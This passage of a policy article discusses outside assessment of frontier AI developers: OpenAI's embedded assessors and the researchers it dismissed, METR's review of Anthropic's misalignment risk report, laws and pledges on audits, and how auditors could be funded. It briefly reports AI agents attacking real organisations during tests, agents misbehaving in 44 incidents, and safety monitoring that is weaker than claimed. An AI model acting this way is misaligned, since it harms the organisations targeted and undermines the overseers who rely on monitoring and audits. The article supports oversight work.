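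OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, argued that assessors will have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

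Both descriptions could be accurate, because the assessors may get everything they need for the four agreed subjects and still be unable to find a problem elsewhere. According to thezvi, none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The terms also let OpenAI decide how to respond to the findings, including whether to delay a model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

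In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators.

According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He is critical of OpenAI, but *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the company as feeling forced to act. A developer that admits outsiders to its most confidential work has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff tell them. If employees ignored the agreed limits, other companies would be more reluctant to admit assessors.

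The three researchers say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's September promise. Korbak called it an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

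These accounts mostly concern different questions. OpenAI could have broken its promise about access and still have had good grounds for the dismissals if the three had mishandled information. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what they shared, with whom, and what rules they had been given.

Whatever the answer, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with assessors. A written rule about what staff may tell assessors, agreed before the work begins, would reduce the risk for both sides. A right of appeal to someone outside the company would reduce it further, because the company would no longer be the only judge of whether an employee had said too much.

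### A second opinion on Anthropic's risk report

In its reports on the risks from its own models, Anthropic makes the argument first, and METR then reviews parts of the reports to check whether the evidence supports it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes by Anthropic.

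On October 20, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it gave more weight to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

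METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how reassuring the agreement can be. As an invented example, suppose that such methods give a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely would be only 61% confident that the risk was low after seeing a "low risk" result (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61).

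A safety argument based on limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. METR separately investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times). The published version omitted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

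Even so, the October review shows that confidential access can help an outsider check a developer's claims. A reader of Anthropic's public report could have noticed gaps in the argument but could not have known about the withheld examples. METR has also agreed to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

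### Duties and pledges

Companies have made most of these arrangements voluntarily. The main rules differ in whether they require outside assessment or only encourage it:

| Rule | Status | What it provides on outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 | Six companies will hire outside auditors |
| **EU AI Act** | Law | Developers of the most powerful general models must evaluate them, and the European Commission can make its own evaluations |
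| **EU Code of Practice** | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Signatories will use independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| **California's Senate Bill 53** | Law | Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors |

President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on September 29, according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

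The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Each company will also hire its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has described its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. That may be true, but the assessors cover a limited set of subjects, far less than an audit of all the company's safety controls would.

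The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent assessment if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

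The developer still chooses the evaluator. A company that does not sign the code must comply with the Act another way, but does not have to follow the code's rule about outsiders. The Act gives the Commission stronger powers: it can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and from August 2026 it can impose fines. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

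California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that they used none. An earlier bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

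California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit is a slow way to check a developer, but unlike any of the November agreements, it allows a court to order the company to hand over documents that it would rather keep private.

In May 2026, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* pointed out that no federal framework required independent assessment of the risks inside AI companies. The Accord did not create such a requirement, since it is voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their systems.

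Another proposal, a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes it as a variation on the proposed federal Frontier Act that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden much state law. A federal law on audits could therefore also remove duties that developers already have, and lawmakers would need to compare the federal and state rules.

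### Four levels of assurance

"Independent assessment" can mean anything from a few days with a public model to months inside a company. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The levels are meant for audits that use secure access to confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims.

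At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time examining particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more of the organisation and its confidential records, so they depend less on its word. AAL-3 calls for deeper and more continuous access. At AAL-4, auditors check continuously and can detect even a determined attempt by the company to deceive them. Governments would need something like AAL-4 to trust one another's compliance with a treaty on AI. Brundage and his co-authors recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

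METR's August investigation probably belongs near the first level. It lasted six days and used data that OpenAI had collected, though METR estimated how much was missing by tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Apollo has more time, four months, but it will examine only four claims, and OpenAI will choose whom Apollo can interview.

The levels help readers tell more reliable outside assessments from less reliable ones. They also show why it matters who selects the documents an auditor sees, as well as how many there are. An auditor who receives a million documents selected by the company may miss a deception that someone free to search a thousand would find.

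### Inside the building or outside it

The strongest argument for embedding assessors is that they find weaknesses. In three weeks, two researchers found several in OpenAI's monitoring, and one METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March. Outsiders without access to internal code could hardly have tested these systems, because the public never uses them. Embedded assessors can also start sooner. METR was working in OpenAI's offices on July 29, ten days after the alert that led the company to link its agents to the break-in.

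Embedded assessors can also ask follow-up questions. METR got its larger set of transcripts by explaining the problem to people who could fix it. A regulator exchanging formal letters with the company's lawyers might have needed months to get the same transcripts.

A company can withdraw an assessor's invitation, and its employees may become the assessor's friends or future colleagues. There are also very few assessors. One of them, METR, has recently reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated incidents, tested monitors at two companies and evaluated new models before release. If METR's methods all miss the same kind of error, that error could go undetected in several companies' safety claims.

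Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct, because other researchers can't check a finding when the company has removed the evidence for it. Even when the redactions are justified, the public has to trust both the assessor's judgement and the company's.

Outside bodies can make up for some of this. A company could give embedded researchers broad access and let a separate body, which does not depend on being invited back, choose the questions and receive the full report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a partial version of this. METR, which has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers could run the models involved and analyse the training data.

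### Pooled funding

Under a pooled scheme, companies would contribute to a common fund according to a fixed formula, so no company could punish an unwelcome finding by reducing its contribution. The fund would appoint and pay the assessors. The experiment in Gujarat used such a pool. Similarly, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, fees from public companies support the body that inspects their auditors.

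A levy to fund evaluators such as METR would be manageable for the largest developers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A 0.1% levy on a company with $50 billion in annual sales would raise $50 million a year. METR's donors have already made it financially independent of AI companies, but their priorities can change, so a levy would be a steadier source of funding.

An insurer could also choose and pay the auditor. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed this in 2002 as part of a plan for companies to insure their investors against accounting errors by the company. The insurer would want an accurate audit because it would have to pay for mistakes. This could work for ordinary harms from AI, such as an agent that pays the wrong supplier. It would work less well for a catastrophe that cost more than any insurer could pay, because the insurer would have little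 reason to care about losses beyond its limit.

If the companies controlled a fund's board, they could still act together to avoid strict assessors. If a government controlled it, officials who wanted a national company to succeed might do the same. Fixed terms for board members and random assignment among qualified assessors would reduce both risks, although random assignment is less useful when only a handful of organisations can do the work.

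METR took no fee for its August investigation, yet OpenAI still decided whether to let it in, which dates to cover and what it could publish, so pooled money would not have changed much. To remove that dependence, a fund would need to come with a legal right of entry and a rule that someone other than the developer decides disputes about redaction.
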